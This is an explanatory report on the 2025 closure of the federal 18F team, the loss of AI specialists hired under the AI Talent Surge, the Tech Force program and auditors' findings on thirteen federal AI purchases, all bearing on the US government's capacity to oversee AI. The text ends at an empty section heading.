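# The loss of 18F and the US government's technical capacity to oversee AI

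## 18F: what it did, why it was closed, and the case for technologists inside government

18F was a team of software engineers, designers and purchasing specialists employed by the US government. It was part of the General Services Administration (GSA), which handles much of the federal government's buying and property, and was named after GSA's headquarters at 1800 F Street in Washington. Between 2014 and 2025 it completed about 450 projects, mostly for other federal agencies, which paid it to build software or help them buy it. GSA abolished the team on March 1, 2025, six weeks into Donald Trump's second term.

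The closure was one of several cuts. The Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), a cost-cutting effort that Elon Musk first led, took over 18F's sister team at the White House, the US Digital Service (USDS), and agencies shed many of the artificial intelligence specialists they had recently hired. Critics say the cuts left the government less able to buy, use and regulate AI. The administration says it removed waste and is hiring new engineers. The dispute raises an older question about how much technical capacity a government needs when companies build most of the technology it uses. Technical capacity means an agency's ability to specify, judge, run and check technology with its own staff.

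### How agencies buy software, and where 18F came from

In a typical purchase, a federal agency writes a long list of requirements, invites bids and awards a large contract that runs for years. The officials who supervise the contractor know purchasing law and the agency's programs, but few of them have written software. Large consulting firms and contractors dominate this market, according to *Learning From the Legacy of 18F* (Eaves and Hartley, 2025). (David Eaves studies digital government at University College London, and Hillary Hartley co-founded 18F.) In *IT Alliance for Public Sector Testimony on 18F and U.S. Digital Service*, Hodgkins (2016) told Congress on behalf of technology contractors that bidders who proposed a cheaper or faster design would almost always be disqualified for departing from the requirements. Mistakes in the requirements therefore tend to end up in the finished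 product. At the same hearing, Representative Robin Kelly cited an online immigration system on which the Department of Homeland Security had spent nearly a decade and $1 billion (House Oversight Committee, *18F and U.S. Digital Service Oversight*, 2017).

The most public failure came in October 2013, when HealthCare.gov, the site for buying insurance under the Affordable Care Act, crashed at its launch. President Barack Obama founded USDS the following August and later called it a "SWAT team", as Route Fifty's *Civic tech leaders worry DOGE is 'tarnishing' its tools to improve government* (2025) recounts. 18F had started five months before USDS. Most accounts trace both teams to the crash, but GSA OIG's *Evaluation of 18F* (2016), a report by the agency's internal watchdog, dates the first discussions of a team like 18F to January 2013. The crash made an existing plan more urgent. Officials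 could recruit from the Presidential Innovation Fellows, private-sector technologists on short government placements, many of whom wanted to stay.

18F worked only for agencies that asked for its help, whereas USDS had White House backing and took on projects in crisis, sometimes without an invitation. An agency hiring 18F signed an agreement and paid by the hour, at rates that reached $205 for senior staff in fiscal 2016 and $250 by early 2025. Some agencies wanted a product, such as the Energy Department's mobile app for finding fuel in a disaster area. Others wanted help with a purchase. For example, 18F drafted the request for bids on a child welfare data system for the Department of Health and Human Services and helped the Social Security Administration plan the purchase of a system for disability cases.

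18F's advice on buying software followed from the way it wrote software. In "agile" development, a team delivers a small working piece, watches people use it, and revises it before starting the next. An agency can buy software in the same way, using several small contracts instead of one large one, so that it sees working software early and can change suppliers if the work is poor.

Federalist, a tool for publishing government websites, shows how the model was supposed to save money. Every federal site must meet rules on security, privacy and accessibility, and Eaves and Hartley put the cost of setting up even a one-page site at $3 million to $5 million. 18F's staff worked for several agencies at once and saw each paying for the same compliance work. They built a platform that already met the rules, so agencies only had to add their own pages. Each additional site then cost almost nothing,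 and projects finished months sooner. GSA later folded Federalist into Cloud.gov, its shared hosting service. These figures come from a co-founder and exclude the cost of building Federalist, so they show a large saving per site but not the net saving.

### The closure

On January 31, 2025, The Daily Wire, a conservative news site, published an article that portrayed 18F as a left-wing unit and included names and photographs of its staff. Musk reposted it early the next morning with the word "Deleted", and wrote on February 3 that the group "has been deleted", although 18F was still operating. Its staff spent February in dispute with Thomas Shedd, a former Tesla engineer who had just become head of the Technology Transformation Services (TTS), the GSA division that contained 18F. The former staff's legal challenge, *Appeal of Terminations and Request for Processing as Class Appeal* (Young,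 Myers, Crumlish and colleagues, 2025), says that 18F employees opposed giving Shedd and DOGE personnel full access to TTS computer systems, and that managers moved sixteen people to other GSA posts before the layoffs.

GSA issued the notices on February 28, and at about 1 a.m. on Saturday, March 1, Shedd emailed staff that GSA had identified 18F as "non-critical". Federal News Network's *After rocky history, GSA shuts down 18F office* reported that the email cited Trump's order for large workforce cuts and a GSA memo against "non-essential consulting", and attributed the decision to "explicit direction from the top levels of leadership". FedScoop's *GSA shutters 18F, possibly leaving agencies in the lurch* reported that employees appeared to have lost their government email accounts immediately.

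Public accounts of the number dismissed range from about 70 to 100, and the best-supported figure is about 85. Bloomberg Law's *Trump Administration Shutters Obama-Era Technology Office 18F* (2025) counted about 85 dismissal notices, a GSA employee gave Federal News Network the same number, and the appeal has five named appellants and about 80 others. The figure of 100 comes from a post by 18F's director, Lindsay Young, quoted by MeriTalk, and seems to be rounded.

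The client agencies had no notice either. The former staff list eleven interrupted projects, including a new weather.gov and a replacement for the failing software that case managers use to track unaccompanied migrant children. At the Alcohol and Tobacco Tax and Trade Bureau, 18F had finished three months of interviews but had not yet written up its recommendations, so the bureau could either drop the project or pay a vendor to start over.

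Later that week Shedd told the rest of TTS that it would shrink by at least 50 percent and keep only work required by statute, policy or the administration's priorities. GSA OIG's *Assessment of GSA's Management and Performance Challenges for Fiscal Year 2026* (2025) put the actual reduction at 67 percent and found that GSA had cut staff widely before it had effective reorganization plans.

In January 2025 Trump renamed USDS the US DOGE Service and placed DOGE inside it. Some of its staff lost their jobs and others quit in protest, Nextgov/FCW's *GSA eliminates 18F* reported. It is hard to establish what remains. Nextgov/FCW's *Digital Government* page describes the former USDS as still doing technology work across agencies. Donald Moynihan, a public policy professor at the University of Michigan, gives a later and bleaker account in *DOGE vs. Civic Tech* (2026). He writes that DOGE's temporary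 arm expired on July 4, 2026, and that the permanent one seems inactive; its website names no employees and still displays many projects from the Biden years.

The government lost almost 20,000 technology workers during the 2025 cuts, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Artificial Intelligence* coverage. 18F's 85 people made up less than half of one percent of that total.

### What 18F had to do with AI

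18F did little AI work. Its *Back to basics in the age of AI* (2024) advised agencies to approach AI with the same practices as any other new technology. The team also advertised a three-month, $400,000 engagement to help an agency put its data in order before attempting an AI service. At $250 an hour, that pays for 1,600 hours, or roughly three people for three months. Former staff listed none of the eleven interrupted projects as AI work. 18F had no authority to regulate AI companies.

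Most of GSA's AI work belonged to teams other than 18F. GSA (2025) described an AI Center of Excellence that wrote a guide to help officials invest in AI. The agency also described a network for government employees interested in AI, a handbook on buying generative AI, and its own part in the federal AI hiring drive. Shedd kept the Centers of Excellence and two fellowship programs for technologists, though he warned that surviving teams could shrink too. GSA also continued to launch AI products. Its USAi platform, which gives agencies shared access to AI tools, opened as a six-month trial in August 2025, according to the U.S. Digital Corps' *GSA Accelerating Government AI Adoption with USAi*.

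Closing 18F therefore removed few AI specialists, but it did remove people who knew how to specify software, question a vendor and test a product on real users. An agency needs those skills for AI as much as for a website. The two-thirds cut across TTS probably mattered more for AI than the closure of 18F did.

### Three claims for technologists in government

The general case for in-house technologists contains three separate claims, and evidence for one of them does little for the others.

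The first argument for employing technologists in government is that an agency without them cannot judge what it buys, because the vendor knows the product far better. On this view, the agency needs someone who understands the technology and earns nothing from the sale to help it turn a need into requirements, tell a workable bid from an implausible one and recognize a fair price. Eaves and Hartley accept that governments should buy most of their technology, but add that a vendor has reason to offer better terms to a customer that could build the product itself. An agency can also hire outside advisers, and Shedd maintained that they would cost less than 18F, but the quality of their advice depends on whether they also hope to sell to the agency. 18F's history cannot settle whether agencies need their own technologists to buy AI, though the thirteen AI purchases that federal auditors later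 examined offer better evidence.

Supporters of in-house technologists also argue that an agency without technical staff cannot check the software it runs. Software changes after delivery, and an AI system that did well in a vendor's demonstration may do worse on the agency's own cases. In August 2024, GSA's inspector general told the agency to tighten the security of its "robotic process automation", software that carries out routine computer tasks in place of employees. The inspector general later reported that GSA's internal IT office had lost 40 percent of its staff and that GSA had asked for another year to make the corrections, citing the loss of key people. The delay caused no known damage, but it is a small example of how losing technical staff can weaken an agency's oversight of its software.

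The last claim is that a government cannot regulate what it does not understand. A rule about AI has to refer to something an inspector can measure, and companies have to expect the inspector to notice a false answer. 18F is weak evidence for this claim because its clients were other public bodies. The relevant expertise is in places such as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the Commerce Department body that tests AI models. 18F and USDS gave technologists a way into government. Mikey Dickerson, then head of USDS, told the 2016 hearing that one aim was to establish a tradition of public service in the technology professions. If fewer technologists enter government by any route, regulators have fewer to recruit from, though nobody has traced that effect from 18F's closure to a particular regulator.

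### The case against 18F, and the replies

Shedd gave the fullest official explanation at a staff meeting five days after the closure. 18F was supposed to cover its costs with fees, but it had fallen about $18 million short in fiscal 2024 and $5 million short in fiscal 2025, according to remarks obtained by FedScoop (*GSA to reduce tech services arm by 50%, eliminate non-statutory work*). Shedd added that its prices were already at the very high end of the consulting market, and that the increase it needed to approach break-even would have made it one of the most expensive technology consultancies in the country.

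GSA's Office of Inspector General (OIG) found in 2016 that 18F had lost $31.66 million since its launch. 18F paid its running costs from GSA's Acquisition Services Fund, which GSA's buying services replenish through fees, and had agreed to repay the full amount. Its own fees covered about 70 percent of its spending in fiscal 2015 and 67 percent in the first nine months of fiscal 2016. Over the same period, managers forecast revenue that never arrived and kept hiring, and the staff grew from 33 people in April 2014 to 201 in March 2016. Staff spent 48 percent of their time on work that clients paid for. The rest included leave, training, nearly 14,000 hours of publicity and 727 hours of branding. In half of the 202 agreements the inspectors reviewed, the period of work began before everyone had signed. GSA's leaders replied that many new programs lose money at first and that they intended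 to recover the losses.

The security findings were worse. GSA OIG (2017) reported that GSA had not approved 86 percent of the software 18F used, and that none of 18F's 18 information systems was properly authorized for the full thirteen and a half months under review. At least two of those systems contained personal information. 18F had created its own approval process and bypassed GSA's IT office, which the inspectors also faulted for allowing it. 18F had many capable engineers but did not submit to checks itself, so technical skill is at best one part of what oversight requires.

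It is less clear how much of this was still true in 2025. In an article that dwells on the team's faults, Federal News Network still judged that 18F had regained some of its clients' trust over the previous four years or so. It also blamed 18F for a 2023 finding that GSA had misled agencies about the security of Login.gov, the government's sign-in service. But 18F had handed Login.gov over to TTS, and the fault seems to lie with the product's later managers.

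Contractors had a different objection. After the 2016 hearing, Hodgkins said they worried about a conflict of interest, since 18F could define what an agency would buy and then supply it, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Lawmakers see promise in 18F and USDS, despite a few warning signs* (2016). In his testimony, he welcomed both 18F and USDS as useful disrupters but complained that their missions were vague and that nobody could measure their value. Contractors stood to lose business to 18F, and Eaves and Hartley report that some lobbied against it. The conflict of interest was still real, because a team that must sell its own hours is not a neutral judge of whether an agency should build or buy.

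The former staff deny that 18F was closed because of cost. Young and colleagues write that its work "mostly paid for itself", which concedes part of Shedd's point, and that clients wanted more work than the team could take on. They add that within about thirty days GSA advertised jobs much like theirs. In their appeal, they argue that the dismissals were retaliation for perceived political views, for supporting diversity programs and for resisting DOGE's access to data. The appeal was still pending in March 2026, according to *A one-year update from 18F* (2026), and there has been no ruling on the retaliation claim. The order of events favors the former staff on the question of cost. Musk announced the deletion four weeks before it happened, the 1 a.m. email relied on the executive orders and the consulting memo, and the detailed figures on losses came at the staff meeting afterwards.

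Eaves and Hartley concede more about money but conclude that 18F should have been reformed. They write that the need to sell its services sometimes kept 18F from the most important problems, and that a successor should have some core funding. But the borrowed money also gave staff time to build shared tools such as Federalist, which no single client would have ordered. On this view, some of the unbilled hours that the inspectors counted as a loss were an investment. Shedd's figures cannot refute this, because they record the fees 18F collected but not what its clients saved. 18F's defenders cannot prove it either. The Stack's *Organisation dedicated to finding federal IT savings abolished by DOGE* repeats one former employee's claim to have saved the Defense Department $500 million, but that claim is only an assertion in a social media post.

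The most searching criticism has come from people who did this work. The Federation of American Scientists' *How to Build Better Digital Service Teams, Initiatives, and Results* (2026) draws on discussions with more than 100 practitioners, who said that USDS, 18F and the other federal teams had no shared strategy and competed for scarce resources. The contractors' spokesman had told Congress much the same ten years earlier. The teams also struggled to spread their successes. The guide's example is Direct File, the free tax-filing service that 18F helped to build, which worked "and yet it didn't change the IRS". Vinton, in *What Did Civic Tech Learn in the Last Decade?*, proposes a stronger central body, a "Department of Digital", and permanent teams inside agencies that are each responsible for a whole service. These criticisms suggest that restoring 18F as it was would repeat some old mistakes,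 but they don't support having fewer technologists.

Moynihan compares civic tech, the movement that produced 18F, with DOGE, which replaced it. Both started from the belief that government technology needed fixing. Moynihan, who interviewed civic tech leaders before and after DOGE took power, writes that their movement put the users of a service first, including the officials who work with it. DOGE had far more power, but little of what it did can be verified. The Government Accountability Office, which audits the executive branch for Congress, found its claimed savings unsubstantiated, and the White House has declined to publish a review. The interviews cover only the civic tech side, and Moynihan was a critic of DOGE from the start. An earlier paper, Moynihan (2024), in *The New Progressives?*, described civic tech as often having "a social justice focus", which helps explain why a team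 that mostly improved websites became a political target.

GSA's inspector general may still publish an independent account of the closure. MeriTalk reported that the office's fiscal 2026 audit plan included an inspection of it, but no such report was among the ten most recent publications the office listed in late October 2026.

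## The AI hiring drive of 2023–2025 and the Tech Force that followed

18F had few AI specialists. The government was recruiting them through a separate drive, the National AI Talent Surge, which President Joe Biden launched in October 2023 as part of Executive Order 14110 on developing and using AI. According to the AI and Tech Talent Task Force's *Increasing AI Capacity Across the Federal Government* (2024), agencies needed people to put AI to work in public services, to write and enforce rules about it, and to oversee government-funded research. The Trump administration dismissed many of the surge's recruits in early 2025 and began a larger program, Tech Force, that December.

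### How the AI Talent Surge worked

Section 10.2 of the order created the task force. White House officials convened it, and its members included GSA's technology division (TTS) and the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), the government's human resources agency. Individual agencies hired the recruits, while the task force ran a shared application page, supported job fairs, tracked the results and worked with OPM to loosen the hiring rules.

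An agency filling a permanent post must normally advertise it, rate and rank the applicants, and give preference to military veterans. OPM granted "direct hire" authority for AI jobs in six occupations, including data scientist, computer engineer and IT specialist. This let agencies skip the rating and ranking and appoint any qualified applicant. Agencies could use it for both permanent and temporary posts, according to MeriTalk's *OPM Authorizes Direct Hire Authority for AI Roles*. About 30 percent of job announcements for AI and related work used the authority, and the Department of Homeland Security relied on it to recruit a 50-person "AI Corps".

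OPM also allowed temporary appointments of up to four years for work that the order required. FedScoop reported that OPM meant these appointments for supporting work, such as assessing an agency's AI capacity, studying its workforce and bringing new technical staff on board, rather than for AI engineering.

Three existing programs supplied more recruits. The Presidential Innovation Fellows placed senior technologists in agencies for a year. The US Digital Corps, which GSA launched in 2021, hired early-career technologists for two-year terms and then moved them into permanent federal jobs. USDS hired experienced engineers.

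The Surge also needed officials inside each agency who would ask for such people. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office whose memos set rules for agencies, addressed this in M-24-10, its March 2024 memo on governing agencies' use of AI. OMB required each agency to have a chief AI officer, a senior official responsible for that use, and asked agencies to name an "AI talent lead" to track and coordinate hiring.

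### How many people it brought in

By March 31, 2024, five months after the order, agencies had hired more than 150 people directly. The fellowships and USDS had added 22, for a total of at least 172. The three programs planned 72 more hires by the end of August, and agencies planned over 500 by September 2025. Agencies said they still needed more than 350 additional people to meet current needs. These figures exclude the Defense Department, which planned to hire thousands.

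The agencies reported their own numbers, and the totals combine AI specialists with "AI-enabling" staff, meaning anyone whose main duties were important to the success or responsible use of AI, including privacy lawyers, civil rights experts, program managers and recruiters. A lawyer who understands algorithmic bias may well be useful to an agency but usually cannot test a model. The task force separated the two groups only for the GSA fellowships, where it expected 35 AI specialists and 51 AI-enabling fellows in 2024. The headline total is therefore a poor guide to how many recruits could have examined an AI system themselves.

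The task force surveyed 161 federal employees at 36 agencies, and about half said they lacked access to the data, software or computing power needed to build, test or audit AI. More than half thought their organization did not have the right positions to build, manage or buy it. The sample was small, but the results suggest that hiring alone would not have given agencies the technical capacity they wanted.

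Daniel Ho of Stanford Law School welcomed direct hire but warned that the talent surge could turn into a "talent blip" without a forecast of the government's AI staffing needs and a formal job category for AI work. OPM had produced neither and was more than a year and a half late with work that an earlier law required.

### Why the newest staff went first

Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on January 20, 2025, his first day back in office. This ended the Surge's mandate but did not dismiss anyone, because federal appointments rest on civil service law, not on the order that prompted them. The dismissals came over the following weeks. Bennett's *Trump Pushes Out AI Experts Hired By Biden* cites former officials who said that DOGE had fired hundreds of recent technology hires while removing thousands of probationary and fixed-term employees across the government. Other recruits lost their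 jobs when DOGE absorbed USDS and GSA closed 18F.

Federal employment law gives the newest staff the least protection. A person hired into a permanent civil service job normally spends a year on probation, and many people in posts outside the competitive system wait two years for full appeal rights. Until then, an agency can dismiss them quickly, and they can appeal only on narrow grounds. Agencies can also let fixed-term appointments expire. To remove an established employee, an agency must document misconduct or poor performance, or carry out a formal layoff, which usually requires 60 days' notice and favors longer-serving staff.

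The Surge had done much of its hiring in 2024. An engineer who took a permanent job that June would still have had four months of probation left in February 2025. Direct hire had sped up recruitment but did not shorten probation. Nothing in Bennett's account suggests that DOGE considered each person's skills. On April 3, OMB issued M-25-21, which replaced M-24-10 and kept the chief AI officers. In it, OMB told agencies to recruit people with experience of "designing, deploying, and scaling AI systems".

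Angelica Quirarte, a recruiter who joined the Biden administration in early 2024, told Bennett that she had helped hire about 250 AI experts in less than a year. She estimated that by April 2025 about 10 percent of them, or roughly 25 people, were still in the federal government. Quirarte knew the group well, but she had resigned 23 days into the new administration. The White House and OMB did not respond to Bennett's questions.

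### What the Digital Corps reveals about the 10 percent estimate

The US Digital Corps provides partial evidence of whether people hired in the Surge stayed in government. In August 2024 it took in 70 fellows, more than 40 of them for AI-related projects, and GSA (2024) presented the class as part of the Surge. Two years later the program graduated 71 fellows, its largest class yet. Kuang (2026), in *Celebrating the largest-ever U.S. Digital Corps graduating cohort*, reported that 87 percent, or about 62 people, were continuing in full-time government jobs. This is GSA's own figure, since Chris Kuang directs the program.

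Nearly everyone who entered in 2024 appears to have finished, though the two classes may not match person for person. If so, the Digital Corps alone still had more than 40 AI fellows in April 2025, well above the 25 people that Quirarte's estimate implies for the whole cohort. If her 250 included the fellows, at least 16 percent of the cohort remained. If she left them out, adding them gives about 65 remaining out of 290, or 22 percent. Her 10 percent is therefore probably too low for the Surge as a whole, though it may be right for people whom agencies hired directly. Several other former officials told Bennett that most of the recruits were gone.

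The fellows were new and on two-year terms, like many of the people DOGE removed, but they kept their jobs, which also shows that weak legal protection did not make dismissal inevitable. They may have been spared because of who employed them. LawAI's *US Tech Force* explains that GSA formally hired the fellows and lent them to other agencies. Thomas Shedd kept the fellowship programs when he closed 18F.

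Some of the graduates had done work directly relevant to oversight. Two fellows at the Health Resources and Services Administration built a public dashboard on the organ transplant system and led the first transfer of critical patient safety data from contractors' systems to the government's. Others redesigned the website of FedRAMP, the program that certifies cloud services as secure enough for agencies to use.

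However, the record class reflects recruitment under Biden, so it is a poor guide to the program's current state. As of May 2026, the Digital Corps had not taken in a new class since Trump's return, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Tech Force set out to hire 1,000 technologists last year* (2026). GSA did recruit a 2026 class of the more senior Presidential Innovation Fellows.

### The wider loss of technology staff

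Perhaps 200 Surge recruits left, a small part of a much larger loss. Nextgov/FCW's *Agencies lost around 20,000 tech workers last year* (2026) used OPM data to count 19,519 technology employees who left between January 20 and December 31, 2025. The figure covers IT management, computer science, computer engineering, data science and telecommunications. It does not separate AI specialists from people who maintained networks or ran help desks, so it does not measure how much AI expertise the government lost.

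The figure also counts departures without subtracting hires. Agencies hired about 2,300 technology workers over the same period, replacing about one in eight of those who left, for a net loss of 17,228. The replacement rate was higher across all occupations. GAO's *Federal Agency Workforce Changes* (2026) found that 22 large agencies hired about 127,000 people in 2025 while nearly 378,000 left, or about one hire for every three departures. The comparison is rough because GAO's count covers the whole year and includes temporary staff.

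Only about 450 of the technology departures were formal layoffs. Many of the others retired, resigned or accepted the administration's offer of deferred resignation, which let people give notice and leave later. The administration emphasizes that most departures were voluntary. Many former employees say they resigned under threat of a layoff or because the workplace had become toxic. Both can be true, since the email making the offer also warned employees that their jobs might not be safe.

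Nextgov/FCW reported that the departures stalled an overhaul of a system for tracking diseases such as tuberculosis, slowed the modernization of tax systems and put a health benefits program for postal workers at risk of failure. Greg Barbaccia, the federal chief information officer, acknowledged "quite a bit of disruption" but said the government had not seen major system disruptions across the board.

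### Tech Force

OPM announced Tech Force on December 15, 2025. The program is meant to place 1,000 early-career engineers, data specialists and project managers in agencies for two years, under a few experienced managers from industry. About 30 companies, including Microsoft, Nvidia, OpenAI and Palantir, signed up as partners at the start. They help train the recruits and can nominate their employees, who take leave to work for the government.

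Tech Force pays much more than the Digital Corps. Its recruits enter at grade 14 of the 15 grades on the General Schedule, the main federal pay scale, and earn $150,000 to $200,000. Digital Corps fellows in Washington start at grade 9 and $86,000. One person familiar with the program told Nextgov/FCW that the Tech Force applicants lacked the experience usual at grade 14 and that it was unclear how their new colleagues would react. But Eric Sidle, chief information officer of the Department of Housing and Urban Development, called the candidates impressive and wanted to hire 50 to 100 of them, according to FedScoop's *Tech Force director says roughly 200 have been hired through the program* (2026).

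OPM director Scott Kupor first hoped to reach 1,000 hires by the end of March 2026 (Federal News Network, *OPM seeks early-career talent for ‘Tech Force’ federal hiring initiative*, 2025). In late May, agencies had hired about 200 people, but only 10 had started work. About 60 were at work in June. In November, Kupor put the number at "just about 500 engineers" (Alder, *Scott Kupor says OPM has 500 Tech Force engineers*, 2026). That is half the goal, but about twice the number Quirarte said the Surge recruited in its first year. It is also about 3 percent of the net loss of technology staff in 2025, and the new hires are mostly replacing people who knew the government's systems better.

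A shortage of applicants did not cause the delay, since the program had received 6,000 applications by early 2026. On June 2, Kupor (2026) told agency heads in *Current OPM Cross-Government Hiring Actions* that 911 Tech Force candidates had passed OPM's screening and were available to hire. OPM screens applicants centrally, but each agency must choose, hire and pay for its own recruits. Kupor's memo listed the steps where hiring tended to stall: finding interview panelists, classifying the jobs, confirming funding, starting security checks and onboarding recruits. LawAI had foreseen much of this, because an earlier fellowship, the Presidential Management Fellows, had the same division of labor. Over that program's last ten years, on average half of the finalists OPM selected never got a federal job.

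Agencies also had trouble with slow processing and hiring rules. Dawn Zimmer, the Energy Department's chief information officer, said in FedScoop's *OPM wants to leverage talent exchanges that would place feds in industry* that bringing in a new hire could take a month once the paperwork reached the personnel office. Pete Waterman, the director of FedRAMP, was temporarily put on administrative leave for writing on LinkedIn that veterans' preference was making it hard to hire Tech Force candidates. The Surge's direct hire authority had set that preference aside. Tech Force instead uses Schedule A, which is faster than ordinary hiring but generally keeps the preference. *GSA official says veterans' preference in federal hiring is hampering tech recruiting* (Newhouse, 2026) quotes an outside workforce expert who said that many hiring rules had gone decades without an update and had become "procedural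 hurdles".

That choice of hiring route also meant that technologists laid off in 2025 got no priority for the new posts. Agencies usually have to give priority to qualified federal employees who have been laid off, but Kupor told Nextgov/FCW that the rule does not apply to Tech Force.

Tech Force also differs from the Surge in purpose. The Surge explicitly sought people who could write and enforce AI policy. LawAI notes that Tech Force's listed projects include deploying AI, developing applications and modernizing data, but not evaluating or monitoring AI models. Its recruits may help agencies build and run technology without adding much to the government's ability to regulate it.

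The managers on loan from industry also pose a problem for oversight, because the Justice Department has allowed them to keep company stock that they have earned but do not yet fully own. Conflict-of-interest rules still bar them from official actions that would benefit them financially, but several partner companies sell AI to the government, and an employee with stock in one of them is badly placed to judge its products. Few people are involved, with about 15 managers in the pipeline in May.

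### Kupor's case and Mulligan's warning

Kupor argues that the government was short of technical skills long before 2025 and that its workforce is too old. He told Washington AI Network (2026) that young engineers should not have to feel they were "making a 40-year decision", that movement between government and industry can be healthy for both, and that applicants should need skills but not a degree. He would like Tech Force to grow to 5,000 or even 10,000 people. In August 2026, OPM set a goal for early-career workers to make up at least 33 percent of all outside hires (Newhouse, 2026, *OPM tells agencies to put tech recruiting at the center*).

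Kupor is right that the shortage is old, since the same complaint led to the Surge. But the 2025 cuts made the age gap worse. Max Stier, head of the Partnership for Public Service, a good-government nonprofit, said the share of federal employees under 30 had fallen from 8.9 to 7.9 percent. He also fears that the administration will fill the empty posts with loyalists. OPM's published selection process for Tech Force offers some reassurance because it relies on an outside technical assessment, a resume review and interviews, but the agencies make the final choice.

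Deirdre Mulligan, who directed the National AI Initiative Office in the Biden White House, told Bennett that, beyond the loss of the people fired, the dismissals would make others "think twice" about working for the government. People with scarce skills want to know that they will still have a job the next day. Asked whether the turmoil of 2025 had hurt recruitment, Kupor said it "unequivocally" had not.

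The application numbers give Kupor's view some support. Six thousand people applied to Tech Force within about two months, while the Digital Corps received just over 2,000 applications in 2024, its record year. But the Digital Corps had only 70 places, so it drew about 29 applicants per place, compared with 6 for Tech Force at that stage, even though it paid far less. Tech Force's higher salary may also have offset some of the damage to the government's reputation. Neither comparison shows whether experienced AI specialists, who have more to lose by changing jobs, now avoid federal work.

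Retention will be a better test of trust than applications. Of the first Digital Corps class, 95 percent stayed in government after their fellowships. Tech Force recruits may also apply to stay, but the program does not lead into permanent jobs as the Digital Corps did. LawAI recommends letting those who finish take permanent posts without competing against the public. In November 2026, Representative James Walkinshaw, a Virginia Democrat who had called Tech Force a "band-aid" at its launch, sponsored a House bill to give such fellows a faster path to permanent jobs (Newhouse 2026, *Federal tech fellows would get an expedited path to permanent jobs*). OPM's first Tech Force fellow started in May 2026, so Congress has until about May 2028 to act before the first two-year terms expire.

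## Buying AI: thirteen federal purchases examined by auditors

GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026) provides the most detailed evidence on how agencies buy AI and the technical help they need. The auditors examined thirteen purchases: four each at the Defense Department and the Department of Homeland Security, three at Veterans Affairs (VA) and two at GSA. They read 44 contracts and agreements that agencies had signed between September 2018 and February 2025, and interviewed officials at those four agencies and the Commerce Department.

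The purchases range from a chatbot for building maintenance to software that detects seizures in patients. GAO picked them for variety, not at random, so they show how AI purchases go wrong but can't be used to estimate how often that happens.

OMB wrote the government's current rules for buying AI only after agencies had signed these contracts. In memo M-25-22, *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government*, OMB director Russell Vought (2025) told agencies what to do at each stage of a purchase. The memo's contract rules apply to bids invited from the end of September 2025 and to later renewals of older contracts. They exempt intelligence agencies and national security systems, which probably excludes some of the military purchases in GAO's sample. The memo is still a useful standard for judging these purchases, because much of what OMB asks for is work that only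 a technical person can do.

### Defining the need and judging the offers

An agency must first decide what the AI should do. A technical expert can turn a general aim, such as finding damaged houses after a storm, into requirements for data, computing power and accuracy. OMB told agencies to convene a team with expertise in areas such as IT, cybersecurity, privacy, law and purchasing at this stage. The agency must also judge early whether the system is likely to be "high-impact", which broadly means that important decisions about people's rights or safety would be based on its output.

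The Defense Department skipped much of this work on Maven, a program that searches satellite and other imagery for potential targets, which people then assess. It wanted the technology quickly and at first funded Maven without well-defined requirements. The program worked in short cycles and needed vendors to deliver something every week, but the early contracts were not clear enough for officials to hold vendors to account for those deliveries. Officials have since added measures of model performance to their requirements for follow-on contracts.

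Agencies sometimes acquire AI they did not request. GSA bought software for tracking building maintenance, and the vendor offered a chatbot as an extra. Agencies can get new features quickly this way, but GAO warned that a contract without terms for AI raises the risk of unexpected costs and of "model drift", a decline in reliability over time.

Once bids arrive, an expert helps decide which of the vendors' claims matter and how to check them. VA officials told GAO that they lacked the technical expertise to set effective criteria for comparing bids for Automated Decision Support, a system that helps assess veterans' benefit claims. If the criteria are poor, the bid with the most points may not offer the best system, even if officials score carefully. OMB now advises agencies to ask for demonstrations and tests in conditions close to actual use, including on their own networks.

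Maven's officials compared vendors another way, by giving small contracts to several companies and trying out their products before committing to a larger purchase. 18F had advised agencies to do much the same with ordinary software.

Judging a proposal also means judging its price. The Army wanted AI targeting software for the XM-30, an infantry combat vehicle with a very small crew, and received proposals with license fees of around $300,000 per vehicle per year, on top of the price of the vehicle. Army officials calculated that the licenses would cost more than $500 million a year, which implies a fleet of more than 1,600 vehicles. The Army rejected the offer and is looking for a cheaper arrangement.

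Multiplying a fee by the number of vehicles takes no engineering expertise, but judging whether the software is worth the price and what other terms a vendor might accept is harder. GAO does not report who advised the Army, so it is unclear whether in-house technologists were the reason it turned down a bad offer. Technical knowledge matters more for costs that a bid leaves out. Officials at Project Linchpin, the Army's effort to build shared AI infrastructure, said that government buyers often count the cost of training a model but overlook the cost of the computing infrastructure needed to run it for years.

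### Writing the terms, testing and monitoring

The Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) bought a system that used aerial images to identify buildings damaged in disasters. FEMA could not share the results with other federal agencies or the states because it had not secured certain data rights in the contract. A lawyer can draft a data rights clause, but needs someone who understands the system to explain what it will produce and who will need the results. Even Maven's officials, who held a two-day meeting on data rights with legal and contracting staff, said afterwards that they needed more training.

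In M-25-22, OMB told agencies to specify in their contracts who owns what and to avoid terms that would tie them to one vendor. Contracts must also bar vendors from using an agency's non-public data to train commercial AI without the agency's explicit consent.

OMB encourages agencies to test AI before signing a contract and throughout its term. For independent tests, agencies should use data that closely resembles what the system will handle in use and that the vendor cannot see, since a vendor could otherwise tune its product to the test. Building such a test requires someone who knows both the agency's work and how models fail. Officials at the National Institute of Standards and Technology, part of the Commerce Department, told GAO that no well-defined universal tests exist yet because AI services are so varied and complex.

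FEMA's staff noticed that the damage model had trouble telling types of dwelling apart, and they expected it to make mistakes on images from regions unlike those in its training data. They told the vendor about these weaknesses but did not document them. FEMA then kept the vendor for another twelve months, and colleagues elsewhere who used the same contract might never have learned of the weaknesses.

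VA made a similar mistake with a system that searched veterans' survey answers for signs of suicidal thoughts. It dropped the system in January 2023, before putting it into regular use, because the improvement over existing tools did not justify the extra cost. The decision was sensible, but officials kept no record of what they had learned, even though VA had several other AI purchases aimed at preventing suicide.

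After the purchase, experts check that the system still works and that the vendor is doing its job. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency relies on them to oversee the vendor of a system that looks for unusual activity on computer networks. The agency's officials had trouble getting access to data scientists and cybersecurity experts, and reported that this caused delays.

An agency also needs a contract that lets it require checks. FEMA's second tool used generative AI to help communities plan for disasters. FEMA bought it through an existing contract because a new one would have taken too long. That contract limited the terms FEMA could add, and FEMA could not require the vendor to test the tool after the purchase. FEMA had retired both of its tools by February 2026, but GAO does not give the reasons.

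### What the purchases imply about 18F

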